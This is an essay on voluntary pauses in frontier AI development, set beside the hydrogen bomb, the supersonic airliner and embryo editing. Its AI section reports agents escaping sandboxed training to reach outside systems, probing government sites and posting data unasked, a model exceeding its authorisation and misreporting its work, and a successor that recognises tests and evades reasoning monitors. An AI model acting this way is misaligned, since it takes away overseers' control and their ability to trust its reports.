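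*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing a task well) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff ran smaller ones to test the safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

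OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its more capable models used tools. If the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company estimated that monitoring raised the computing cost of the covered work by about 20%.

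Under this rule, uncertainty is enough reason for employees on duty to stop a run. On 20 September, an agent training to search for information found a gap in the filtering of internet address requests and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its closed environment. The system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they did not end the run for another two and a half hours. If the alert was in the highest class, the response was much slower than the August rule required. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

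*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. The pause also covered evaluations and any use of the models with tools.

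OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it restarted training on 1 October, after barring internet access during training of its most advanced models, but did not announce this until 23 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* puts the suspension at 11 days, which would mean it began on the day of the incident. KSL dates the incident to 2 September, which does not fit that count and may be a misprint.

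OpenAI set the condition for resuming training and decided for itself when it had met that condition. On 22 October, three weeks after training restarted, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. A thorough search of any large computer network will probably find some, so this does not prove that OpenAI resumed too early. But an outside check before the 1 October restart would have made the company's confidence more credible.

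Other developers had similar problems. In early September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused part of its training.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model could do more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

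OpenAI's own researchers raised the objection, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

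These faults are connected. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful but also more likely to try something nobody allowed. If it then gives a false account of its work, the user may never find out.

The decision went beyond OpenAI's firmest written rules. The company's thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons concern a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes tiers for loss of control, but most were still "exploratory". As with Mythos Preview, people inside the company used their judgement to stop the launch.

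OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. It was in the middle of its second training pause in three months, the California attorney general's office was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) noted that Altman had recently joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Waiting was also easier because GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks before. Still, OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month, and it cited its researchers' test results as the specific reason.

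OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra but soon replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by the middle of November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

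Honest reporting had improved less. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

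OpenAI thus released a model that was weak in reporting, one of the two areas in which the company had found GPT-6.1 Astra deficient. Leaving out an obstacle may be much less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 Astra concealed, and the instructions in Codex help. But outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's standard for an acceptable result. Good scores are also less reassuring when a model recognises tests, because it may behave better when it suspects that someone is watching.

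### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

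The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is so small because rivals keep working and Anthropic's own research continues. The delay may still be useful to Anthropic if the company fixes weaknesses that would be harder to fix once training had begun.

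| Halt | Who raised the concern | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model | OpenAI staff | OpenAI | Nearly nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff | Anthropic's leadership | From April 2026, with no end date set |
| OpenAI's first training pause | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold for longer |
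| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI staff testing cyber capabilities | OpenAI, under its written framework | About four weeks |
| OpenAI's second training pause | OpenAI's monitoring system and reviewers | OpenAI | Until 1 October 2026, about 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI researchers | OpenAI | Permanent, but a successor came out within about seven weeks |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic; no incident cited | Anthropic, as Amodei announced | At least six weeks from late November 2026 |

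### Do internal checks work?

The companies have evidence that they can catch problems themselves. Employees found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI cancelled the launch. Nobody outside the company had reported those faults, so nobody outside could have stopped the model in September. The monitoring system caught the agent within minutes on 20 September, whereas a panel that met every quarter would have learned of it weeks later. OpenAI accepted higher computing costs and research delays to make such monitoring possible.

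The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence against relying on developers' internal checks. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring did not then cover every training run in which models used tools, so its checks missed some places where an escape could start. The company tightened its rules only after the damage. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did learn from the failure, but because it writes its own rules, it can also relax them.

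In October 2026 Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang had helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

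They called the Hugging Face investigation and the summer's work with outside auditors some of their proudest achievements, and did not argue that the internal checks had always failed. They complained that this work depended on employees who could disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to do either. If conduct that was normal one month could get someone fired the next, they wrote, nobody would know what was allowed.

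The letter also answers several accusations. The three denied leaking information to a news site about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni said their contacts with outsiders had been part of their jobs and that they had tried to follow rules that were still changing. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

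This is one side of an employment dispute, and companies have good reasons to protect confidential information. But even if the company was right, a researcher who has found a fault in the next model will notice that three people working on safety lost their jobs, and may decide to say less. OpenAI's researchers risk their salaries, and often their shares in the company whose product they are judging, whereas Axon's board members risked only a part-time post when they resigned.

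The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, support open discussion with other safety researchers, and not make its models harder to monitor. The last request concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which monitors can check for signs of trouble. The three wrote that companies relying on such monitoring should not pursue developments that weaken it. The next month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which could evade these monitors better in some tests.

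OpenAI has supported some outside scrutiny. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which in Amodei's proposal means offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements. Altman wrote that slower progress was worth accepting and that competition did not justify recklessness. The findings METR and Redwood reported on 22 October show that outsiders were still examining OpenAI's systems that month.

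Evaluators with this access would know far more than Axon's board did, but they still could not stop a launch, and the company could withdraw their badges. OpenAI's earlier plan for an outside council had similar limits, since its members were to advise on the line between useful capability and misuse.

Academics who welcomed the decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra wanted a check that the company could not remove. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such decisions should not depend solely on a voluntary process, and that outsiders needed a way to find out how companies made them. He warned that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said nobody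 would expect the manufacturer to sell such a car.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable government rules rather than talk of slowing down. He said that the more companies talked about slowing down, the less changed. His criticism fits the short pauses better than it fits GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI abandoned.

Voluntary restraint also does not bind anyone who disagrees with it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Trump told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

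The strongest internal power, the Safety and Security Committee's authority to stop a launch, remains hard to judge. OpenAI's leadership accepted its researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case does not show what would happen if the chief executive wanted to launch and the committee objected. The 2025 undertakings would give the committee legal grounds to prevail, but its part-time members would first have to learn of the fault, probably from OpenAI's employees.

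## Government advisers overruled: the hydrogen bomb and the supersonic airliner

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the legal power to stop a launch, but scientists who advise an American president have no such power over government projects. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers opposed building a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on it three months later, and the United States tested its first device in 1952. In March 1969 a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin advised the government to end its supersonic airliner project. President Nixon decided about six months later to continue, but the airliner was never finished because Congress ended its funding in March 1971.

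### The Soviet test

Congress created the General Advisory Committee in 1946 to advise the Atomic Energy Commission on scientific and technical matters (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*, 1952). Its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the atomic bomb. The other eight members included the Nobel prizewinning physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, Harvard president James Conant, and California Institute of Technology president Lee DuBridge.

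The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, two or three years sooner than American intelligence had predicted. Lewis Strauss, one of the commission's five members, wanted a "quantum jump" in weapons to restore the American lead, and proposed the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, Strauss himself urged his colleagues to consult the advisory committee. He also raised the subject with an aide to Truman, who found that the president seemed to know nothing about the weapon.

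Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942, was already recruiting supporters. Two of them, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez of Berkeley, flew to Washington and had lunch on 10 October with Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The bomb therefore had a powerful sponsor in Congress almost three weeks before the advisers met.

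### The advisers' report

The committee met from 28 to 30 October. Its witnesses included weapons scientists and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose chairman, General Omar Bradley, said the bomb's main advantage would be psychological. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority effort to build the bomb. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden, but had written that he would need to hear good arguments before recommending against it.

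The General Advisory Committee (1949) first explained how the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, would work. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. In the Super, an atomic bomb would heat tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused with those of deuterium, a cheaper form. That reaction would then ignite a much larger mass of deuterium. The members thought only a test explosion could show whether the larger mass would ignite, but they still gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Their technical doubts were a reason to avoid a crash programme, but hardly justified giving up the bomb for good.

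The majority argued that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. In the same report, the committee asked for more production of bomb material and for battlefield atomic weapons, so it was not proposing disarmament.

The moral objection came from the weapon's explosive power. Engineers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium, and even a bomb an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles. An attacker could not confine such an explosion to military targets. The committee wrote that using it would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

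The members disagreed about what the government should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge, wrote in a majority annex that the United States should never produce the bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. They hoped to limit the scale of future wars by example. In a minority annex, Fermi and Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made the more limited request that Truman invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, and would still have atomic bombs for retaliation. They did not say what should happen if the Soviet Union refused to join. Hewlett and Duncan presume that the two would then have reluctantly favoured development.

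### A divided commission

The five commissioners split three to two over what to do with this advice. Lilienthal (1949), the commission's chairman, told Truman of the split in a memorandum of 9 November that appears in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

| Who | Build the bomb? | What should the president do? |
|---|---|---|
| Six advisers | Never | Renounce it publicly, without conditions |
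| Fermi and Rabi | No, subject to the Soviet response | Invite other countries to make the same pledge |
| Lilienthal and Sumner Pike | Not at this time | Announce the decision and the reasons |
| Henry Smyth | Not at this time | Also offer new arms control talks, and review the decision early if they fail |
| Gordon Dean and Strauss | Yes, if diplomacy fails and the military agrees | Approach Moscow secretly first |

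Lilienthal was the only commissioner who came close to the advisers' position, and he had offered Truman his resignation two days earlier. Smyth preferred a refusal partly because the president could reverse it more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Dean thought renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly and would shake western Europe's confidence.

### The case for the bomb

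McMahon told Truman in a letter of about 5,000 words on 21 November that the advisers had contradicted themselves. He asked why they singled out the Super for objection if atomic bombs could do the same job. He calculated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles.

McMahon was comparing the weapons bomb for bomb. The commissioners had compared the arsenals the country could build with its limited reactors and raw materials, and told Truman that by 1956 a programme of Supers might not greatly increase the area the country could destroy. Paul Fine, a commission physicist, reached a similar conclusion in December for all but very large Supers. McMahon's better argument was that dropping a few Supers on industrial areas would free hundreds of atomic bombs for use against airfields and ports in the same few hours, leaving the enemy less able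 to strike back.

The dispute was partly about how many Soviet targets were large enough to justify such a weapon. McMahon conceded that only two or three cities were said to be large enough, but he added fleets, oil fields and troops as possible targets. The armed forces could have studied the question properly, but in December John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, complained that their representatives still would not estimate the bomb's military value.

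McMahon also saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage. He cited the firebombing of Tokyo, which by his figures had killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. This is a serious objection to singling out one weapon, but a weaker answer to the advisers' fear of a bomb with no upper limit on its explosive power, which would make it far easier to kill on that scale.

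In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States should not unilaterally renounce a weapon that an enemy could be expected to have, and doubted that "a government of atheists" would hold back on moral grounds. He also corrected the commission's warning that about ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, since later studies had put the number at many hundreds. He reminded Truman that in 1945 a panel including some of the same advisers had recommended research on the subject.

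Hewlett and Duncan think that some of the advisers and commissioners lost their protection as technical experts by opposing the hydrogen bomb on non-technical grounds. McMahon told his colleagues that Oppenheimer's committee had gone far beyond its competence. The committee's legal remit was technical, but the commission had asked it whether the country would use such a bomb and what it would be worth compared with atomic bombs. Nobody could answer those questions with physics alone.

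### How Truman decided

Secrecy hurt the advisers more than their opponents. The advisers could not campaign in public, and after a senator mentioned the Super on television, Truman told McMahon and the attorney general on 26 November to stop leaks. In January the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the advisers' arguments. Bradley described it to McMahon's committee, but Truman treated the paper itself as confidential advice, so Lilienthal could not send it to Oppenheimer for a reply.

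The leaks continued, and by mid-January the bomb was front-page news. Readers learned of the dispute but could not read the advisers' case. When McMahon's committee questioned the commissioners on 27 January, Smyth and Pike would say only that they had opposed the bomb in November.

Truman had asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson for a joint recommendation. They agreed on one on the morning of 31 January and took it to him at about 12:35, in a meeting that ended before 12:45. When Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings about relying on weapons of mass destruction, Truman interrupted. He said a quiet review would have been possible without the senator's remark, but there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead. He also said Soviet behaviour left no choice.

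In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In a directive to Lilienthal the same day, he told the commission to find out whether the bomb was technically feasible. That was less than the all-out effort that every adviser at the October meeting had opposed, but in early March Truman secretly ordered one, according to The New York Review of Books. By then the commissioners had learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had discussed hydrogen bomb ideas at wartime Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy.

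The advisory committee was meeting in Washington on 31 January, and Lilienthal went to tell its members about the decision. Some thought they should resign. He urged them not to leave so soon that it would look like a protest. They also had a duty to keep silent about the decision, whereas Axon's advisers could resign over the Taser drone and explain why.

Nobody else was in a position to enforce the advice. The commission could only advise the president, and it was divided. Congress could have refused to fund the bomb, but the members who knew most about the subject were leading the campaign to build it.

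### Could restraint have worked?

The government declassified most of the advisers' report in 1974. Herbert York afterwards concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. He had run the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, so he was not an opponent of nuclear weapons in general.

The dates of the first tests support the case for waiting. The United States exploded a device of about ten megatons in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested one whose design could be made far more powerful. If the American government had held back in 1950, it would probably have had several years, and a growing stock of atomic bombs, before it faced a comparable weapon. It could also have kept up theoretical work, as one of the advisers, Oliver Buckley, proposed in December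 1949.

McMahon answered that detecting a Soviet test would be little use if the United States was by then too far behind. How far behind it would have been is hard to estimate. The Americans tested a device within three years of Truman's order, but only after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new design in 1951. A country that was only watching for Soviet tests might have taken longer to find that design.

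The hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example looks weaker. Soviet scientists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the example the majority wanted to set would not have changed Soviet policy, and Stalin would have had little reason to keep the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted. The United States might still have been safe if it had waited, because its safety would have depended on its atomic bombs and its ability to detect a test.

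In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Strauss, withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him.

### An airliner that failed its own tests

President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic airliner in 1963, mainly because Britain and France were developing one, Concorde. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history sympathetic to the plane's critics, he told Congress that unsolved technical problems, poor economics, or too much disturbance from sonic booms could be reasons to redirect or end the project.

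A plane flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, called a sonic boom, along its whole route. Kennedy's proposal limited the jump in air pressure to 1.5 pounds per square foot at cruising speed. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot, for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and 27% of the residents polled did not feel they could learn to live with the noise.

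Boeing, which won the contract, could not make its original design work. The FAA accepted a plane of 750,000 pounds, more than twice the weight Kennedy had specified, with an expected boom of 2 pounds per square foot while cruising and 3.5 while accelerating. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds to nearby thunder or an explosion. The FAA changed the specification, whereas a drug company that sets a stopping boundary in advance finds it awkward to ignore the result.

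Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner when he took office in 1969. A committee of senior officials found that its economics were doubtful and that a very high percentage of people who heard its sonic booms would find them intolerable. One of the committee's panels also reported that the foreign competition behind the project was not materialising, because Concorde's prospects were in doubt. Garwin's panel of outside experts went further and advised the government to end the development contracts and withdraw its support. Garwin, who worked at IBM, had helped to design the hydrogen device that the United States exploded in 1952.

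On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that the supersonic airliner project would continue, because he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport. His administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Lee DuBridge, who had signed the majority annex against the hydrogen bomb, was now Nixon's science adviser. In March he had written that the government should not subsidise the plane. A year later he told a congressman, "I am a soldier," and he said he shared the president's faith that industry would solve the plane's problems.

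### Garwin goes to Congress

Representative Henry Reuss soon obtained the officials' review, which had been hidden in the Department of Transportation, according to American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane*. The review made almost no difference at first, and Congress approved the 1969 funds by about the same wide margins as in earlier years. The plane's chief supporters in the Senate, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, came from Boeing's home state of Washington and controlled money that other senators wanted for their own states.

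Garwin's report stayed secret, but DuBridge had mentioned it in public, and several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He described how the FAA had relaxed its requirements each time Boeing failed to meet them. He also said that the plane would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The figure comes from the decibel scale, on which every ten decibels means ten times the sound energy. The airliner would have produced 125 decibels of perceived noise, against a limit of 108 for new subsonic jets:

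10^((125 − 108) / 10) = 10^1.7 ≈ 50

Garwin then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited the plane's supporters in Congress one by one. In 1970 the House approved funding for the plane by 176 votes to 172, but in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. In March 1971 both houses agreed to end the project.

Opponents of the plane had meanwhile sued for Garwin's report under the Freedom of Information Act, in *Soucie v. David*. A district court dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived it on 13 April 1971, about three weeks after Congress ended the funding. The written report became public only later, so it cannot have swayed the vote. Congress could, however, hear from Garwin himself, and it knew that the White House was hiding his advice.

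Garwin was one of several people who turned Congress against the plane. William Shurcliff, a Boston physicist, had run the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom from his home since 1967, and more than 100,000 people bought his handbook. Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned that a fleet of such planes might damage the upper atmosphere. The economist George Eads drew a map showing that most states would pay more in taxes for the plane than they would receive in contracts. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money in a tight budget, and that expert testimony about the plane's defects settled the matter. Garwin's share of the influence is impossible to measure, but he had the authority of someone the White House had consulted.

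### Why the money stopped for one and not the other

Congress funded both projects and could have ended either as effectively as the NIH could cut off a biologist's grant. In both cases, the members with the most influence over the project wanted it. McMahon read the advisers' report aloud to his committee in January 1950, but in a closed session, to colleagues who mostly agreed with him, and the advisers could not take their case to anyone else. Twenty years later, Magnuson and Jackson called in every favour they could, but lost because the airliner had become an election issue and other senators had to explain their votes.

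The subject made that possible, because Garwin could discuss engine noise on television without revealing a military secret, and voters near an airport could imagine it. The consequences of a hydrogen bomb were more remote in 1949, and its supporters could say that a mistake might mean losing a war, whereas overestimating Concorde risked only wasting public money.

Rivalry also proved a much weaker reason to build the plane. Congress halted the American work, but the foreign projects that the United States had feared went ahead and produced 20 Concordes and 17 Soviet Tu-144s, all with heavy government subsidies, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. The countries that built these planes gained little from them.

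## Developers who do not recognise the panel: embryo editing and mirror life

Scientists who call for restraint may be unable to stop developers who never asked for their advice, just as Congress could end the American supersonic airliner but not its foreign rivals. Leading gene-editing researchers said in 2015 that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A scientist in China did so in 2018, and in 2025 American start-ups were preparing to try. A group of biologists made a similar appeal about mirror life in 2024, when the ability to create it was probably at least a decade away.

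### What heritable editing involves

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts the DNA there, and scientists then try to steer how the cell repairs the cut. When doctors edit a patient's blood or liver cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change, but a child who was edited as an early embryo can pass the change on to later generations.

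Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains why embryo editing is still unsafe. CRISPR sometimes cuts the wrong place, or the cell repairs the cut badly. It may also change only some of an embryo's cells, which biologists call mosaicism. Clinicians can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result from those cells is weak evidence about the rest.

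The medical need is also small. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease. One 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year. There may be more cases elsewhere, including perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa whose children would all have sickle cell disease. Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, concluded from the small numbers that editing's real use was improving healthy children, which is what many opponents of embryo editing fear.

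### The condition set in 2015

In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, gathered a small group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists in Napa, California. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had organised Asilomar forty years earlier, took part. Writing in *Science* that spring, the group strongly discouraged anyone from trying heritable editing in patients while discussion continued, even where the law allowed it. About a month later a team in Guangzhou published the first edits to human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies.

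That October UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and opposed any editing that would change a patient's descendants, as UN News (2015) reported. In December the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington. Baltimore chaired its twelve-member organising committee, which included Berg, Doudna and two scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

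National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) gives the committee's conclusion. The members thought it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing unless and until" two conditions were satisfied:

- "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved", after weighing the risks, benefits and alternatives; and
- "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

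The committee added that any clinical use should proceed only under regulatory oversight. Laboratory research on embryos could continue, as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

Scientists can use experiments to assess the first condition, but the second is much harder to judge because the committee did not say whose consensus it meant or who would decide that it existed. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. In 16 of those countries, majorities also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Supporters and opponents of embryo editing could therefore each cite the survey as evidence that society agreed with them.

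### How He Jiankui read the guidance

The American academies began a year-long study of gene editing at the summit, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute. Their report, published in February 2017, was more permissive than the summit statement. It concluded that regulators might one day allow trials of heritable editing if the aim was to prevent a serious disease, no reasonable alternative existed, and the researchers accepted strict oversight and long-term follow-up. The report recommended continued public debate but no longer made broad consensus a condition.

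He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, cited the 2017 report to support his plans. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV normally uses to enter cells. In late November 2018, as scientists arrived in Hong Kong for a second summit, he announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana.

The experiment plainly failed the report's tests. The embryos had no disease to correct, and clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. The work was also secret. Yet in the same week He Jiankui and his colleagues published ethical principles that included editing only for serious disease. He Jiankui accepted this general rule but decided for himself that his case met it. *The CRISPR Journal* later retracted the article because the group had not disclosed its work on embryos.

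That December the heads of the American academies of science and medicine and the Chinese Academy of Sciences called in *Science* for more specific criteria. Such criteria would have made his reading harder to defend, but the existing wording already ruled out the experiment. The larger problem was that no international body was responsible for examining a plan before a pregnancy began. Some American scientists who knew of his intentions later said they had advised against them, but none warned publicly.

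In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan. The court found that he and two colleagues had forged an ethics approval. Chinese rules from 2003 already barred clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors relied on a general offence. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

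### A moratorium or criteria?

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment and restated the 2015 position in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). But they also thought it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Some researchers considered this the wrong response to a breach.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for an explicit moratorium on heritable editing. Four of them, including Berg, had served on the 2015 committee. The group wanted governments to promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally for about two years, assessed it openly, and established that its citizens broadly agreed.

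Doudna and Baltimore did not sign the *Nature* proposal for a moratorium. Doudna preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium had no clear end and offered no route to responsible use. Baltimore worried that the word "moratorium" would make a rule hard to revise. The proposal partly addressed both objections by setting a fixed period and a procedure for what would follow. Still, the long American block on funding fetal research gave them some reason to worry about pauses that never end.

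The dispute was over who should decide when a clinic could start such a pregnancy. Nobody involved thought one should in 2019. Criteria alone would let a scientist conclude that his own experiment qualified, as He Jiankui had, whereas the proposed moratorium would require a government to act first.

The academies kept setting criteria for embryo editing. In a 2020 report with Britain's Royal Society, they wrote that it was "difficult to envision" a way to confirm, before a pregnancy, that every cell in an embryo carried the right edit. The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, said that researchers had not established that the technique was safe and that the public debate was unfinished.

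### Bans that applied without a panel

The 2015 committee acknowledged that many countries already prohibited heritable editing. Germany, Britain and Canada passed their laws before CRISPR became an editing tool. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that barred the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions. They found no country that expressly allowed it.

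In the United States, the main barrier is a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for roughly a decade. It stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials with edited embryos. Since such a trial needs the FDA's permission, nobody can lawfully run one.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US spending rider | Anyone who needs the FDA's permission for a trial | Privately funded laboratory research, and pregnancies abroad |
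| British fertility law | Clinics and researchers in Britain | Licensed laboratory research |
| Chinese criminal law since 2021 | Anyone who implants an edited embryo in China | Laboratory research, and work abroad |
| Broad Institute licences | Companies that license its CRISPR tools | Other tools, and internal research at nonprofit institutions |

The last of these is a private contract. The Broad Institute, a research centre run with Harvard and MIT, licenses two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, which change DNA without cutting both strands. Its written licences forbid any use for human germline modification. A start-up wanting to use these methods on embryos would need different terms, even in a country with no law on embryo editing.

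These rules make it hard to credit the summits with the absence of edited babies in most countries, though the summits may have helped governments keep their bans. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University thinks the American rider "held a line" while discussion continued. But the rider lapses unless Congress renews it, so people who want to edit embryos can try to persuade Congress instead of scientists.

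### The 2025 call and the start-ups

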